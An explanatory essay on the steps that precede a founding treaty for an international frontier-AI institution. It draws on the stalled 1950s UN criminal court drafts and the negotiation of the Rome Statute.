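# How international institutions for frontier AI are created, and what must come before a founding treaty is drafted

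## What a founding treaty is and what can come before it

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They had in mind a body that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI models pass certain capability thresholds. International bodies with powers to verify usually rest on a treaty, which raises the question of what has to happen before anyone drafts one.

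Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change often. In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gave GPT-4 and Claude as examples of systems that are competent at tasks as different as coding, art and business planning. Such models can also develop abilities that nobody designed into them.

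Maas sorts the problems that AI raises by how much cooperation they need. A single country can deal with some of them alone. Others are easier to handle if countries coordinate, because otherwise companies face conflicting rules or move to wherever the rules are loosest. A few, chiefly the most extreme risks from advanced systems, may require cooperation. Safety from these risks depends on broad and lasting compliance, but a country that regulates strictly may fear falling behind one that does not. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, expressed the same worry when he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

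Governing AI across borders may not require a new institution. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for new bodies but also describes alternatives. A country or bloc with a large market can regulate at home and rely on companies to follow the same rules abroad. A country that controls part of the chip supply can restrict exports. And many international lawyers hold that existing law on human rights, war and state responsibility covers AI.

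### From proposal to working organisation

A founding instrument is the text that creates an international institution. For a formal intergovernmental organisation, such as the World Trade Organization, it is normally a treaty. The steps leading to such a treaty have a usual order, though real cases skip or reorder some of them.

The process starts with a proposal, which can come from anyone and commits nobody. Experts then tend to study it. According to IISD (2018), a research institute, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on gaps in the existing law after a September 2017 summit on a proposed Global Pact for the Environment, and set up a working group to discuss the report. A treaty conference was only one of the options before that group. Sometimes experts go further than a report. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the General Assembly,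 writes complete draft articles.

Prenegotiation comes next. These are the talks in which states decide whether to negotiate, about what and with whom. Scholars disagree about when it begins. William Zartman, whom Pantev quotes in *Negotiating in the Balkans*, says it begins when one party considers negotiation and tells the others so, and ends when they agree to formal talks or when one party drops the idea. Raymond Cohen uses the word only for contacts after the parties have agreed to negotiate. Zartman's definition is more useful for new institutions, because it is often unclear whether states will negotiate at all.

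Pantev also sets out Brian Tomlin's five stages of prenegotiation: identifying a problem, searching for options, one party committing to negotiate, the others agreeing to negotiate, and setting the parameters. At the third stage, the discussion shifts from whether to negotiate to what the negotiation will cover. Drawing on five case studies, Janice Gross Stein found that prenegotiation set the limits of the later talks in every case. Even when the parties finished prenegotiation with only a rough agenda, they had settled what the talks would exclude.

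Saunders (1984) argued in *The Pre-Negotiation Phase* that, in many conflicts, persuading the parties to commit to a negotiated settlement takes longer and is more painful than reaching agreement afterwards. He was an American who had worked on the Arab-Israeli peace process, and he counted almost thirty years out of thirty-five in which the parties would not talk to each other. He also thought that talks would fail until the parties shared some common definition of the problem. William Ury objected, in a comment printed beside the chapter, that Egypt had seen the problem as sovereignty and Israel had seen it as security, and that this difference made their peace possible.

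Both men had in mind enemies settling a conflict, so their evidence applies only loosely to founding an organisation with scores of members. Ury's point still seems to hold, though. One government might want an AI institution because it fears losing control of the models, another because it fears losing access to them, and both could sign the same text.

If prenegotiation succeeds, it ends in a negotiating mandate, a formal decision in which states instruct a named body to negotiate a text. A preparatory committee of states turns a draft into a text ready for a diplomatic conference, where states settle the wording and adopt the text. The order of these steps can vary considerably, as two recent UN cases show.

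- **Crimes against humanity.** The International Law Commission had already written draft articles. Governments debated them in the General Assembly's legal committee over two resumed sessions and sent in written comments. Only then did the UN General Assembly decide to convene a treaty conference, for three weeks in early 2028 and three more in 2029. The Assembly also convened a working group, to meet throughout the first session of the conference's preparatory committee, so that governments could discuss the articles and prepare formal amendments to them, according to the United Nations.
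- **Biodiversity on the high seas.** Here the Assembly created a preparatory committee in June 2015 to recommend what elements a treaty might contain. The UN General Assembly expressly put off deciding on a conference until that committee had reported. The mandate to write the text came on 24 December 2017, as recorded in the United Nations' *Intergovernmental Conference on an international legally binding instrument*.

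In the first case, jurists wrote a full text and states then decided what to do with it. In the second, states spent two and a half years on the elements before they told a conference to write the treaty. An expert text and a text under negotiation can be written years apart, so anyone who claims that interest must come "before drafting" has to say which draft they mean.

Adoption fixes the treaty's wording but does not yet bind anyone. States next sign, usually subject to ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a signatory takes on no positive duties under the treaty but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat its purpose. Ratification is the step by which a signatory agrees to be bound. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, and there is generally no deadline. To ratify, the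 government must deposit a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the official or state that keeps the treaty; a vote in the national parliament is not enough. A state that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession.

A treaty binds its parties once it enters into force. The drafters choose the condition for entry into force, and their choices vary widely. Two states were enough for a 1956 convention on slavery, and three for the agreement that founded the International Vaccine Institute. The tobacco control convention needed forty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. A waiting period of thirty days to twelve months often follows the last required ratification. Some treaties also let willing states apply them provisionally before the threshold is reached.

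A new institution still needs staff when its treaty enters into force. States often create a preparatory commission, a temporary body that works between the treaty's adoption and its entry into force. It drafts the first budget, the staff rules and the agreement with the host country. Despite the similar name, it is different from the preparatory committee, which works before adoption. Once the treaty is in force, the members meet, adopt a budget, decide how much each will pay and choose someone to run the organisation. Even after every legal step is complete, the institution may be unable to do much if its members are slow to pay or to lend it good people.

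### Routes that need no new treaty

An existing body can create a new one by resolution. The United Nations' handbook on final clauses records that the UN Economic and Social Council created the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1985. The committee monitors a 1966 human rights treaty, but the five other committees of its kind at the time were created by their own treaties. The General Assembly can also set up subsidiary bodies under the UN Charter. This route can be quick because it needs a vote and some money but no ratifications. However, a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a state to open its laboratories to inspectors.

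Existing agencies can also decide for themselves to take on new work. Maas and Villalobos describe proposals to give the G20, the group of large economies, a coordinating committee on AI, and to change the mandate of a UNESCO research centre. The UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications already deal with AI in their own fields. Maas doubts this route because these bodies were founded for other purposes. A general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into any one field, and adapting each agency is slow.

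The lightest route is a political declaration, in which governments state what they intend without taking on legal duties. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Governments can keep meeting for decades without such duties, as they do in the G7 and the G20, which Maas and Villalobos call informal intergovernmental organisations. They also point to a drift in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements, which they think should temper hopes for new organisations.

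A framework convention falls between these routes and a full treaty. It is a treaty that sets principles and establishes a standing meeting of the parties, but leaves detailed duties to later protocols. For example, states adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets, five years later.

### How governments show that they want an institution

Demonstrated state interest means acts by governments that show they want an institution, ranked by how much a government gives up to take them. This is a stricter standard than expressed support, because governments express support for many things they never act on.

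| Act | What it costs the government |
|---|---|
| Giving a speech | Some embarrassment if it later changes course |
| Joining a joint statement | Compromise on wording, and a public position shared with others |
| Sponsoring a resolution | Diplomats' time, and favours spent on finding votes |
| Offering money or a seat for the headquarters | A line in the budget, or premises and legal privileges for the staff |
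| Giving a negotiating mandate | Delegations for several years, and the risk of having to refuse the result in public |
| Ratifying | New law at home, duties abroad and, in most organisations, yearly contributions |

The September 2026 call sits on the second rung. Signature, which the table leaves out, falls somewhere between a mandate and ratification.

The ranking is rough and can be wrong in two ways. First, a government may vote for a mandate without wanting a treaty. Saunders worried about parties who enter a negotiation in order to block movement, and outsiders can't tell their votes from anyone else's. Second, the same act can be harder for one country than for another. A country with no AI developers gives up very little by ratifying a treaty that restricts the training of frontier models, while for a country that hosts the leading companies, even a speech in favour could be politically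 damaging. Counts of signatures or ratifications don't reflect this difference.

### States an institution cannot do without

An indispensable state is one without which an institution cannot do the job it was created to do. Some environmental and disarmament treaties take effect only after particular kinds of state have joined. According to the United Nations handbook, this requirement is meant to bring in from the outset states with large interests in the subject, the main funders, or states crucial to carrying out the treaty.

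The drafters can name the states that must ratify before the treaty enters into force, or they can require ratification by states that together account for a set share of an activity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists forty-four states, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, and it cannot enter into force until all of them have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed fifty-five parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

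The difference matters for bargaining because each listed state can hold up the treaty alone under the test-ban rule, while under the Kyoto rule a single country could do so only if it produced more than 45 per cent of the group's emissions. Either kind of condition tends to delay entry into force, but a treaty with neither risks taking effect without the states that matter most.

For frontier AI, the obvious candidates for indispensable states are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Neither was among the first signatories of the 2026 call (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). But which states are indispensable depends on what the institution is for. A scientific panel could probably produce useful reports without the formal backing of either government, provided that researchers from both countries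 took part. An agency that inspected AI developers could not work without access to the companies. One that tracked advanced chips would also need the Netherlands, home of the firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Interest from many states can be enough to pass a General Assembly resolution, but it may do nothing to interest the indispensable states, so the interest of each group has to be recorded separately.

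### Which should come first

Some argue that states should show interest before anyone drafts a treaty, because a text that no government has asked for is unlikely to lead to one. Others argue that a draft helps create that interest, because governments cannot judge what they would gain or give up until they see it written down.

Both camps have reason for caution. Maas recalls that international lawyers have sometimes "jumped the gun", as in a 1950s debate about a treaty for the centre of the Earth, and that governments have missed openings that did not come back for decades. Mixed positions are also possible. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have called on countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the General Assembly, to draft a treaty for an AI safety agency. Jurists would write the first text, but only after states had requested it.

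Earlier institutions provide a way to test these positions, if the same questions are put to each of them:

- Who wanted the institution, and how far up the ladder of costly acts did they go?
- Who wrote the text, and did the first draft come before or after states gave a mandate?
- Which states were indispensable, and what did they do?
- How long did it take from the first proposal to a working body?
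- What resulted: an institution that did its job, a weaker one, or a text that never took effect?

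## The international criminal court drafts that stalled, 1948 to 1957

In 1937, governments in the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, agreed on a convention for an international court to try people accused of terrorism, but it never entered into force. Fifteen years later, when the UN was collecting opinions on a broader criminal court, the British government wrote that there had been plenty of terrorism since 1937 and the earlier court had never sat.

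The UN's own attempt produced far more documents. Between 1949 and 1953, jurists and diplomats wrote two opposing reports and two draft statutes (founding treaties) for a court, but no diplomatic conference followed. The case is directly relevant to the order of steps because the General Assembly asked for a draft early and explained why.

### Whether a court was desirable

The Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948. Article VI requires people accused of genocide to be tried either in the country where the crime took place or by an international criminal tribunal whose jurisdiction the states concerned have accepted. No such tribunal existed, and on the same day the Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study whether a court for genocide and other international crimes was desirable and possible. It also asked the Commission to consider a criminal chamber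 of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states.

The International Law Commission gave the question to two of its members, Ricardo Alfaro of Panama and Emil Sandström of Sweden. Alfaro favoured a court. According to the Commission's summary of his report, Sandström thought a court would be desirable only if it was effective, and he advised against this one because he expected it to be defective.

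The members then argued over what "desirable" meant. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 43rd meeting* (1950), Manley Hudson, an American, preferred to read it as "needed", because he could not say that a desire for a court "existed generally in the world". He saw no point in discussing the desire for something if nobody felt the need for it. The Commission nevertheless concluded that a court was both desirable and possible, according to its *Question of international criminal jurisdiction*. It advised against a chamber of the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties and trying individuals would have required amending the court's statute.

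The Assembly neither accepted nor rejected this advice. On 12 December 1950 it appointed a committee of seventeen states to draft a statute, saying it could not take a final decision "except on the basis of concrete proposals". It thus chose to have a text drafted before finding out whether states wanted the court.

### The draft of 1951

The committee met in Geneva throughout August 1951. Fifteen states took part, and India and Peru were appointed but sent nobody, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on International Criminal Jurisdiction* (1952). The Soviet Union and its allies had no seats. An American chaired the committee, and a Dane served as rapporteur, the member who drafts the report.

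Some delegates wanted the committee to stop at once and tell the Assembly that any attempt to create a court would meet insurmountable obstacles and could damage relations between states. Most of the others replied that the Assembly had asked for a draft and would judge for itself whether a court was wise. The committee went ahead on the understanding that no delegate would commit his government by taking part or by voting. This made it easier to write a text, but it also makes the committee's votes weak evidence of governments' interest in a court, since a government could help write the statute just by sending a lawyer to Geneva for a month.

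The delegates first had to decide how to create the court. All of them agreed that amending the UN Charter would remove most of the difficulties, but the majority thought an amendment was out of the question in the political climate of 1951. That left an Assembly resolution or a treaty. With a resolution, the court could draw on the UN's budget and staff. But the Assembly could hardly give a subsidiary body powers it lacked itself, and it was doubtful that the Assembly had any power to administer justice. A later Assembly majority could also abolish the court. The objection to a treaty was that only some UN members would join. The committee rejected a resolution by 8 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, and then chose a treaty by 6 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions.

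The requirement of state consent shaped almost everything else in the draft. The delegates decided, by 6 votes to 1 with 5 abstentions, that a state would not come under the court's jurisdiction merely by joining the statute, because they feared that many states would otherwise stay out. Members would confer jurisdiction separately, through a further treaty covering a type of crime, a special agreement about a single case, or a declaration by one state. The court could try someone only if both the state of the accused and the state where the crime had allegedly taken place had conferred jurisdiction, so the accused's own government could prevent a trial by not conferring it. A proposal to make either state's consent enough failed by 4 votes to 3.

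The General Assembly would also have to approve each grant of jurisdiction. The delegates worried that a few states might otherwise invent a crime by treaty and send people to the court for it.

Three kinds of complainant could bring a case: the General Assembly, an organisation of states that the Assembly had authorised, or a member state that had itself accepted the court's jurisdiction over the same kind of offence. The delegates voted 7 to 2 against giving the Security Council this right. A separate committing authority of nine people would first examine the evidence, to protect individuals from frivolous charges. If the evidence was sufficient, a panel of ten, elected by the member states, would choose a prosecutor for that case alone. Several delegates wanted a permanent prosecutor, but the majority thought this would give too much power to one person, who would always be a national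 of some state and might be loyal to it.

The court would have nine judges, no two of the same nationality, serving for nine years. Only states that joined the court would nominate and elect them. The delegates saw little reason for a state to join if non-members could vote too, and they feared that elections in the General Assembly would give the court's opponents a regular occasion to attack it. Since long periods might pass without a case, the judges could keep other jobs. They would receive a symbolic yearly allowance, plus a daily allowance when the court sat.

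Suppose one country accused a minister of another of committing genocide on its territory. It could file a complaint only if both countries were members and had accepted the court's jurisdiction over genocide, and the Assembly had approved. If the committing authority found enough evidence, the court could issue a warrant for the minister's arrest. But no country would have to carry out the warrant, or produce witnesses and documents, unless it had promised to do so in a further agreement. If the court convicted the minister and no treaty covered the sentence, the UN Secretary-General would have to look for a state willing to carry it out.

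The committee's statute lacked provisions that matter in a founding instrument. It had no clauses on ratification or entry into force, which the committee thought the UN could add later. The committee also left out a proposed rule that no judges be elected until a certain number of states had conferred jurisdiction on the court. That rule would have tested states' interest before anyone spent money on a court. The committee recommended a protocol giving the court jurisdiction over genocide but did not find time to write one. The delegates told the Assembly that the question needed several more steps of study before it would be "ripe for decision".

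### Nine replies from sixty members

The Secretary-General sent the draft to governments in November 1951. The Assembly had set a deadline of 1 June 1952 for comments. By 10 September, nine of the UN's sixty members had sent comments, which the Secretariat printed in *International Criminal Jurisdiction* (1952). Only three of the nine replies were dated within the deadline. India and Iraq wrote that they had no comments. The nine did not include the United States, whose delegate had chaired the committee, or Denmark, whose delegate had been rapporteur.

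| Government | View of the court | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | In favour | The draft was generally acceptable, with small changes |
| France | In favour | Every member should have to help with investigations and sentences |
| Netherlands | In favour | The General Assembly should create the court by resolution |
| Pakistan | In favour as an ideal, but not yet practical | The court should not depend on the consent of the accused's state |
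| Israel | Undeclared | Legal comments only, chiefly on the court's ties to the UN |
| Australia | Against for the time being | Political conditions were wrong and there was too little law to apply |
| Norway | Against for the time being | The court might cause friction between nations |
| South Africa | Against for the time being | States did not agree on what counted as an international crime |
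| United Kingdom | Against | States would not hand over their own officials |

Three of sixty governments had backed a court in writing, but they disagreed about its design. France insisted on a treaty, saying a resolution could not create the court. The Netherlands preferred a resolution because nearly all states were represented in the Assembly. France also wanted members to take on duties from the start, which the committee had avoided for fear of driving states away.

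The British sent the longest reply. They agreed with the committee that the court could work only with the consent and active help of states, but asked whether states would give either. In their view, war crimes did not justify a permanent court, since military tribunals and special courts could try them after a war. Neutral judges could sit on the special courts if people objected to the victors judging the vanquished. Crimes such as genocide and planning a war of aggression were almost always committed by officials carrying out state policy, so a government that surrendered the accused would be surrendering its own leaders or people who had obeyed them. The British could think of only two situations in which this might happen, total defeat in war and revolution, so the court would otherwise have almost nothing to do.

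They also argued that if duties would scare states away, as the committee feared, then states did not want a court that could function. A government could take credit for joining this one and have to do "absolutely nothing except contribute to its expenses". They wrote that international institutions exist "to meet an ascertained need, not to test a theory or satisfy an emotion".

The Dutch, by contrast, saw a point in creating the court before any state had conferred jurisdiction on it, since its existence might make states more willing to do so. Some delegates in Geneva had similarly argued that governments could try out the court on single cases and gradually come to trust it. The British replied that nobody should set up a court as a speculation, and pointed to the tribunal of 1937.

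Nobody tested either prediction, since no court was created. But the two governments were closer than they sound. The Dutch assumed that states would confer jurisdiction if "a considerable majority" of them had already voted to create the court, so their argument depended on many states having already shown interest. They disputed that states had to accept the court's jurisdiction before it opened, but gave no reason to think that a draft alone would produce such a majority.

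### The wait for a definition of aggression

The Assembly's legal committee took up the draft in November 1952. On 5 December the Assembly appointed a second committee, again of seventeen states, to explore the consequences of creating a court and how to create one, study the court's relationship with the UN, and re-examine the 1951 text. This committee met in New York from 27 July to 20 August 1953, according to a later United Nations document.

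Jacob Robinson, the Israeli delegate, said that any state accepting the court's authority would surrender its own jurisdiction over international crimes, which he called a "revolutionary step", according to a United Nations record of the debate. The committee changed some provisions in the 1951 draft. It wrote two versions of several articles, one for a court that operated separately from the UN and one for a court closely linked to it, so the court's relationship to the UN was still undecided five years after the Genocide Convention.

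The Assembly was also considering a draft code of offences against the peace and security of mankind, which listed crimes for which individuals would answer, and a definition of aggression. Diplomats understandably tied the court, the code and the definition together, since the code could give the court law to apply and aggression was a central offence in the code.

On 14 December 1954 the Assembly postponed the court until it had considered a special committee's report on defining aggression and had returned to the draft code. The report was ready for the 1957 session, but the Assembly took note of it and postponed both the definition and the code. On 11 December 1957 it postponed the court too, on the ground that the subject was related to the other two and should wait for them. The International Law Commission gives the same reason in its account of the decision.

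The Secretary-General reminded governments of the court in 1968, but the committee that prepares the Assembly's agenda kept both the court and the code off it until there was more progress towards an agreed definition. When a draft definition reached the Assembly in 1974, the Secretary-General raised the matter again. The Assembly said only that it would consider whether to take up the code and the court. It adopted the definition that December, twenty years after the first postponement, but no court followed. The Commission's later work on the code brought the question back, and drafting of the statute that created today's court began only after 1989.

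### A legal obstacle or a convenient reason

The official explanation has some merit. Governments were complaining about gaps in the law before the Assembly used aggression as a ground for delay, as Australia, Norway and South Africa did in their replies of 1952. The gaps also raised a question of fairness. Some delegates in Geneva had insisted that an accused person must know exactly what the charge is, and nobody charged with aggression in 1954 could have known that. Leaving aggression out would also have been awkward, since it had been one of the main charges against the German leaders at Nuremberg.

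However, the 1951 draft did not need a definition of aggression. States would have conferred jurisdiction one type of crime at a time, so the court could have started with genocide. Genocide already had an agreed definition, in a convention that twenty-eight states had ratified by August 1951, and the first committee had asked for a genocide protocol for this reason. A government that wanted a court but was uneasy about aggression could have proposed one that did not cover it.

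The replies of 1952 support the same conclusion. Only the Dutch mentioned the vagueness of the term "aggression" as a difficulty, and they used it to defend the rule requiring the consent of the accused's state, not to ask for a delay. The British objections would have applied even with a perfect definition, because no definition would make a government more willing to arrest its own ministers.

The events after 1974 are an imperfect test of the two readings. States had their definition of aggression and still did not create the court, which seems to count against the official explanation. But the 1974 text was meant to guide the Security Council in judging the conduct of states, and it did not spell out an offence for which a court could convict an individual. The draft code was also unfinished. A defender of the official explanation could therefore fairly say that only part of the obstacle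 had gone.

The governments' motives are harder to establish. A government that wanted to stop the court had good reason to talk about definitions instead, and the fifty or so that sent no comments may have opposed the court, been indifferent to it, or lacked the lawyers to respond. A government could also have sincerely believed that the law was incomplete and been relieved that it was.

The missing definition of aggression seems to have been a real gap, but it also suited governments that had little wish for a court. It can explain why no court could try aggression in 1957, but not why there was no court for genocide. Governments' lack of interest explains that better. The timing supports this reading, since only nine governments had commented by September 1952, more than two years before the Assembly first made the court wait for a definition.

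## How the Rome Statute was reached, 1989 to 2002

Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court in August 1989, fifteen years after the UN General Assembly defined aggression. It wanted a court that could try drug traffickers, an aim that had little to do with the wars that prompted the drafts of the 1950s.

In *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1989), Marjorie Thorpe, Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador to the UN, wrote that the drug trade threatened "to engulf small States". The UN convention against trafficking of December 1988 provided no international way to prosecute people who had the means to escape national courts. According to Thorpe's *Liability for the Illegal Transfer and/or Use of Prohibited Weapons* (1989), her government had earlier put illegal weapons transfers on the General Assembly's agenda, but after long consultations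 it dropped that item in favour of an international criminal court.

Seventeen governments sponsored the draft resolution, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The United Nations' *International criminal responsibility of individuals and entities engaged in illicit trafficking* (1989) lists mostly small Caribbean states, with a few others such as Costa Rica, Libya and Vanuatu. The Assembly responded by asking the International Law Commission to consider the idea. United Nations records show that in 1991 the Assembly asked for more analysis so that it could give the Commission guidance. The Commission sought and received a mandate to write a statute only in 1992.

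The steps up to this point came in almost the same order as forty years earlier, when the Assembly also asked first for a study and then for a draft. Their order therefore cannot explain why the earlier draft stalled and the later one became a treaty.

### What had changed since the 1950s

Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the main negotiations in Rome, and Valerie Oosterveld, a Canadian government lawyer, gave a political explanation in *Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century* (2001). During the Cold War, they wrote, the major powers could not agree on what aggression was and were too suspicious of each other to give up any control. The powers also saw many regional wars as wars between themselves, so a court that tried crimes from such a war would in effect have been trying one of them.

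The Security Council then created a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and another for Rwanda in 1994, both by resolution, so there was no treaty to ratify. According to Kirsch and Oosterveld, the two tribunals proved that an international criminal court could work and that governments now had the will to create one. But the tribunals also gave people a reason to want a different kind of court, because the Council chose which wars to deal with and its permanent members could protect their own citizens by never choosing wars they were involved in.

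Governments could therefore support a permanent court for different reasons. According to a United Nations record, India's delegate told the General Assembly's legal committee in 1994 that Yugoslavia had shown the need for such a court, but he wanted limits on the Security Council's power to send it cases. In 1998 India tried to remove the Council's role from the statute altogether.

The International Law Commission finished its draft in 1994. The draft covered genocide, aggression, war crimes, crimes against humanity and certain crimes defined in other treaties, including drug trafficking. The Commission advised the Assembly to call a treaty conference.

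### A committee on whether to negotiate

Many governments liked the draft but did not want to go straight to a conference. In December 1994 the Assembly set up an ad hoc committee, open to every UN member, to review the text and consider arrangements for a conference. The committee, chaired by Adriaan Bos of the Netherlands, met for less than four weeks in 1995.

Judging by the number of written replies, governments were no keener than in 1952. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1995) lists comments from fifteen governments, when the UN had 185 members. A larger share, nine of sixty, had replied in 1952. A low number of replies is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than the 1952 case alone suggests. What governments wrote and how they behaved once talks began are better evidence.

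The delegates broadly agreed that a treaty should create the court, although some preferred to make it a main organ of the UN by amending the Charter. Some suggested requiring sixty ratifications to ensure wide acceptance, while others wanted no more than twenty or twenty-five to avoid delay. One delegate remarked that the committee's discussions would help states not yet committed to a court to make up their minds. Those states, at least, were not yet interested in a court when the Commission wrote its draft, and the draft may have helped to interest them.

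Delegations disagreed about whether to start negotiating. Many said that the committee had done its work and that negotiators should now prepare a text, in time for a conference in 1997 or even 1996. Others thought many issues were not ready for drafting and warned against unrealistic timetables, since the goal was a working court and not a political signal. As a compromise, the committee proposed to combine further discussion with drafting and left the date of the conference open.

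In the Assembly's legal committee that autumn, Australia asked for a conference in the first half of 1997, while France and China said it was too early to set a date, according to the United Nations' *Committee Is Told Proposed International Criminal Court Should Be Complementary* (1995). Bos told the governments that the court could function properly only if a substantial majority of states accepted it. Trinidad and Tobago, speaking for the Caribbean members, said it was time to prepare a conference, and Ghana's delegate called further theoretical discussion sterile (United Nations, 1995). On 11 December 1995 the Assembly created a preparatory committee to write a text for a conference.

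This mandate covered every stage of negotiation except the last. It came more than a year after the Commission finished its draft, so states had asked for a text before there was a mandate to negotiate. But they separately discussed whether to go on, in a forum where any of them could object. The seventeen-member committee of 1951 skipped that discussion because the Assembly had told it to produce a draft.

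### Working with brackets

In six sessions between 1996 and 1998, the preparatory committee worked out the statute's structure and agreed on complementarity, the rule that the court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. In January 1998 the negotiators also met in Zutphen, in the Netherlands, to consolidate the articles into one draft, according to JURIST's *The Rome Statute*.

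Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on. An article may contain a single bracketed word or three rival versions, each in brackets. This lets negotiators keep drafting without conceding, but also put off the hardest choices. At the end of the third week of the five-week Rome conference, the draft still contained more than a thousand bracketed items or options, according to IPS's *RIGHTS-ICC* (1998), a news agency report. Some delegations were already talking about a second conference.

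By then states had formed groups, which reduced a large number of national positions to a handful. The Like-Minded Group wanted a prosecutor who could open cases without a government complaint, and a court that needed no further consent from states that had joined. A coalition of about a thousand non-governmental organisations worked closely with these states. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the court, described the talks as sharply polarised between the Like-Minded Group and the United States with a few allies. Its account of the American position is consistent with what the United States said in Rome.

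### The final package

Delegations from 160 countries took part in the conference, which opened in June 1998. Kirsch had replaced Bos, who was ill, as chair of the Committee of the Whole, where delegates did most of the bargaining. The committee passed issues to working groups or coordinators, who looked for acceptable wording and reported back. Meetings eventually ran through most of the night.

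The committee's bureau, a small group of officers around Kirsch, wrote its own compromise texts for the disputes this method could not settle. *The Rome Conference on an International Criminal Court* (1999), an account by members of the bureau, describes a discussion paper, then a proposal with limited options, and finally a single package.

The bureau used the earlier papers to test how much resistance an idea would meet. A few delegations still wanted states to accept the court's jurisdiction case by case, much as in the 1951 draft, but the bureau left that option out of its proposal. It offered either automatic jurisdiction over all the main crimes, or automatic jurisdiction over genocide alone, with states choosing whether to accept it for the rest. The part on genocide drew little criticism, so the bureau could tell that governments were coming to accept automatic jurisdiction. Governments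 that wanted more control turned to the question of which states had to accept the court before it could act.

Germany wanted the court to be able to try these crimes wherever they took place. The United States argued that the accused's own state must always consent. South Korea proposed requiring acceptance from only one of four states: the state where the crime took place, the state of the accused, the state of the victim or the state holding the accused. The final package kept only the first two. It also let a joining state refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, an idea that grew out of Japan's attempts to broker a deal.

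In a package deal, delegations accept provisions they dislike to keep others they want. Changing one part can be very hard without losing support elsewhere, as happened with weapons. The bureau left nuclear weapons off the list of weapons whose use would be a war crime, because a ban would have lost the court too much support. Many delegations then refused to ban chemical and biological weapons, the "poor man's weapons of mass destruction", if nuclear weapons were not banned too. The package therefore listed none of the three and allowed a later conference to reconsider the question.

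On 17 July, the last day, Kirsch asked the committee to consider the text as a whole because it was "a very delicate balance". India nevertheless proposed to remove the Security Council's role and to add nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the list of banned weapons. The United States proposed that the court should have jurisdiction over non-members only with their consent. Norway responded each time with a no-action motion, which asks a meeting not to vote on an amendment. This allowed delegates who wanted a nuclear ban to keep the text intact without voting against a ban. The motions passed by 114 votes to 16 on India's amendments and by 113 to 17 on the American one, according to the United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998).

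The committee then approved the text without a vote. In the closing session, the United States asked for a vote that would not record how each country voted. The conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against it.

Offering states a take-it-or-leave-it text produced a treaty on time but angered some supporters of a court. Singapore abstained, complaining of a "strange fix" on jurisdiction that had appeared in the last minutes. Mexico also abstained and criticised the lack of transparency. Trinidad and Tobago, which had asked for a court nine years earlier, abstained too. The new court would have no power to impose the death penalty or, at least at first, to try drug traffickers.

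The adopted statute was nonetheless stronger than the Commission's draft. Kirsch and Oosterveld considered this unusual, since negotiators often weaken the text they start from. Kirsch had reason to present his own conference as a success, but a comparison of the texts supports this claim.

| | Committee draft, 1951 | Commission draft, 1994 | Rome Statute, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What joining means | No jurisdiction without separate consent | Automatic jurisdiction over genocide only | Automatic jurisdiction over the core crimes, with a seven-year exemption available for war crimes |
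| Which states must accept the court | The accused's state and the state where the crime took place | For crimes other than genocide, the state where the crime took place, the state holding the accused and any other state seeking to try the case | Either the accused's state or the state where the crime took place; neither if the Security Council refers the case |
| Who can start a case | The General Assembly, organisations it authorised, or certain member states | Certain member states or the Security Council | Any member state, the Security Council, or the prosecutor with the judges' permission |
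| Power of the Security Council to stop a case | None in the draft | The court could not act on a matter the Council was handling | The Council can pause a case for twelve months at a time |

The change in the last row reversed the effect of a veto. Under the 1994 draft, a case could be blocked for as long as the Council was dealing with the matter. Under the Rome Statute, the Council has to pass a resolution to stop a case, so a veto by one permanent member allows the case to continue.

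### Aggression without a definition

Disagreement over the crime of aggression could have delayed the court again in 1998. The negotiators had not agreed on a definition that could be used in a criminal trial. Britain and the United States insisted that the Security Council should decide whether aggression had occurred, while Egypt wanted the General Assembly to be able to decide as well. But many states refused to leave the crime out of the statute, because the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo had convicted people of it.

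Near the end of the conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed naming aggression in the statute and defining it later, and the final text did this. The court could try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes as soon as it opened, but it could not try aggression until its members had adopted a definition of the crime and conditions for trying it. They adopted both at a review conference in Kampala in 2010, twelve years after the Rome conference.

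A short clause was thus enough to work around the lack of an agreed definition of aggression, the Assembly's official reason for postponing the entire court in 1954. This adds to the doubts about that reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by 1998 negotiators could draw on the two tribunals' experience of trying the other crimes. Even a court that could not yet try aggression would have plenty of work and tested law to apply.

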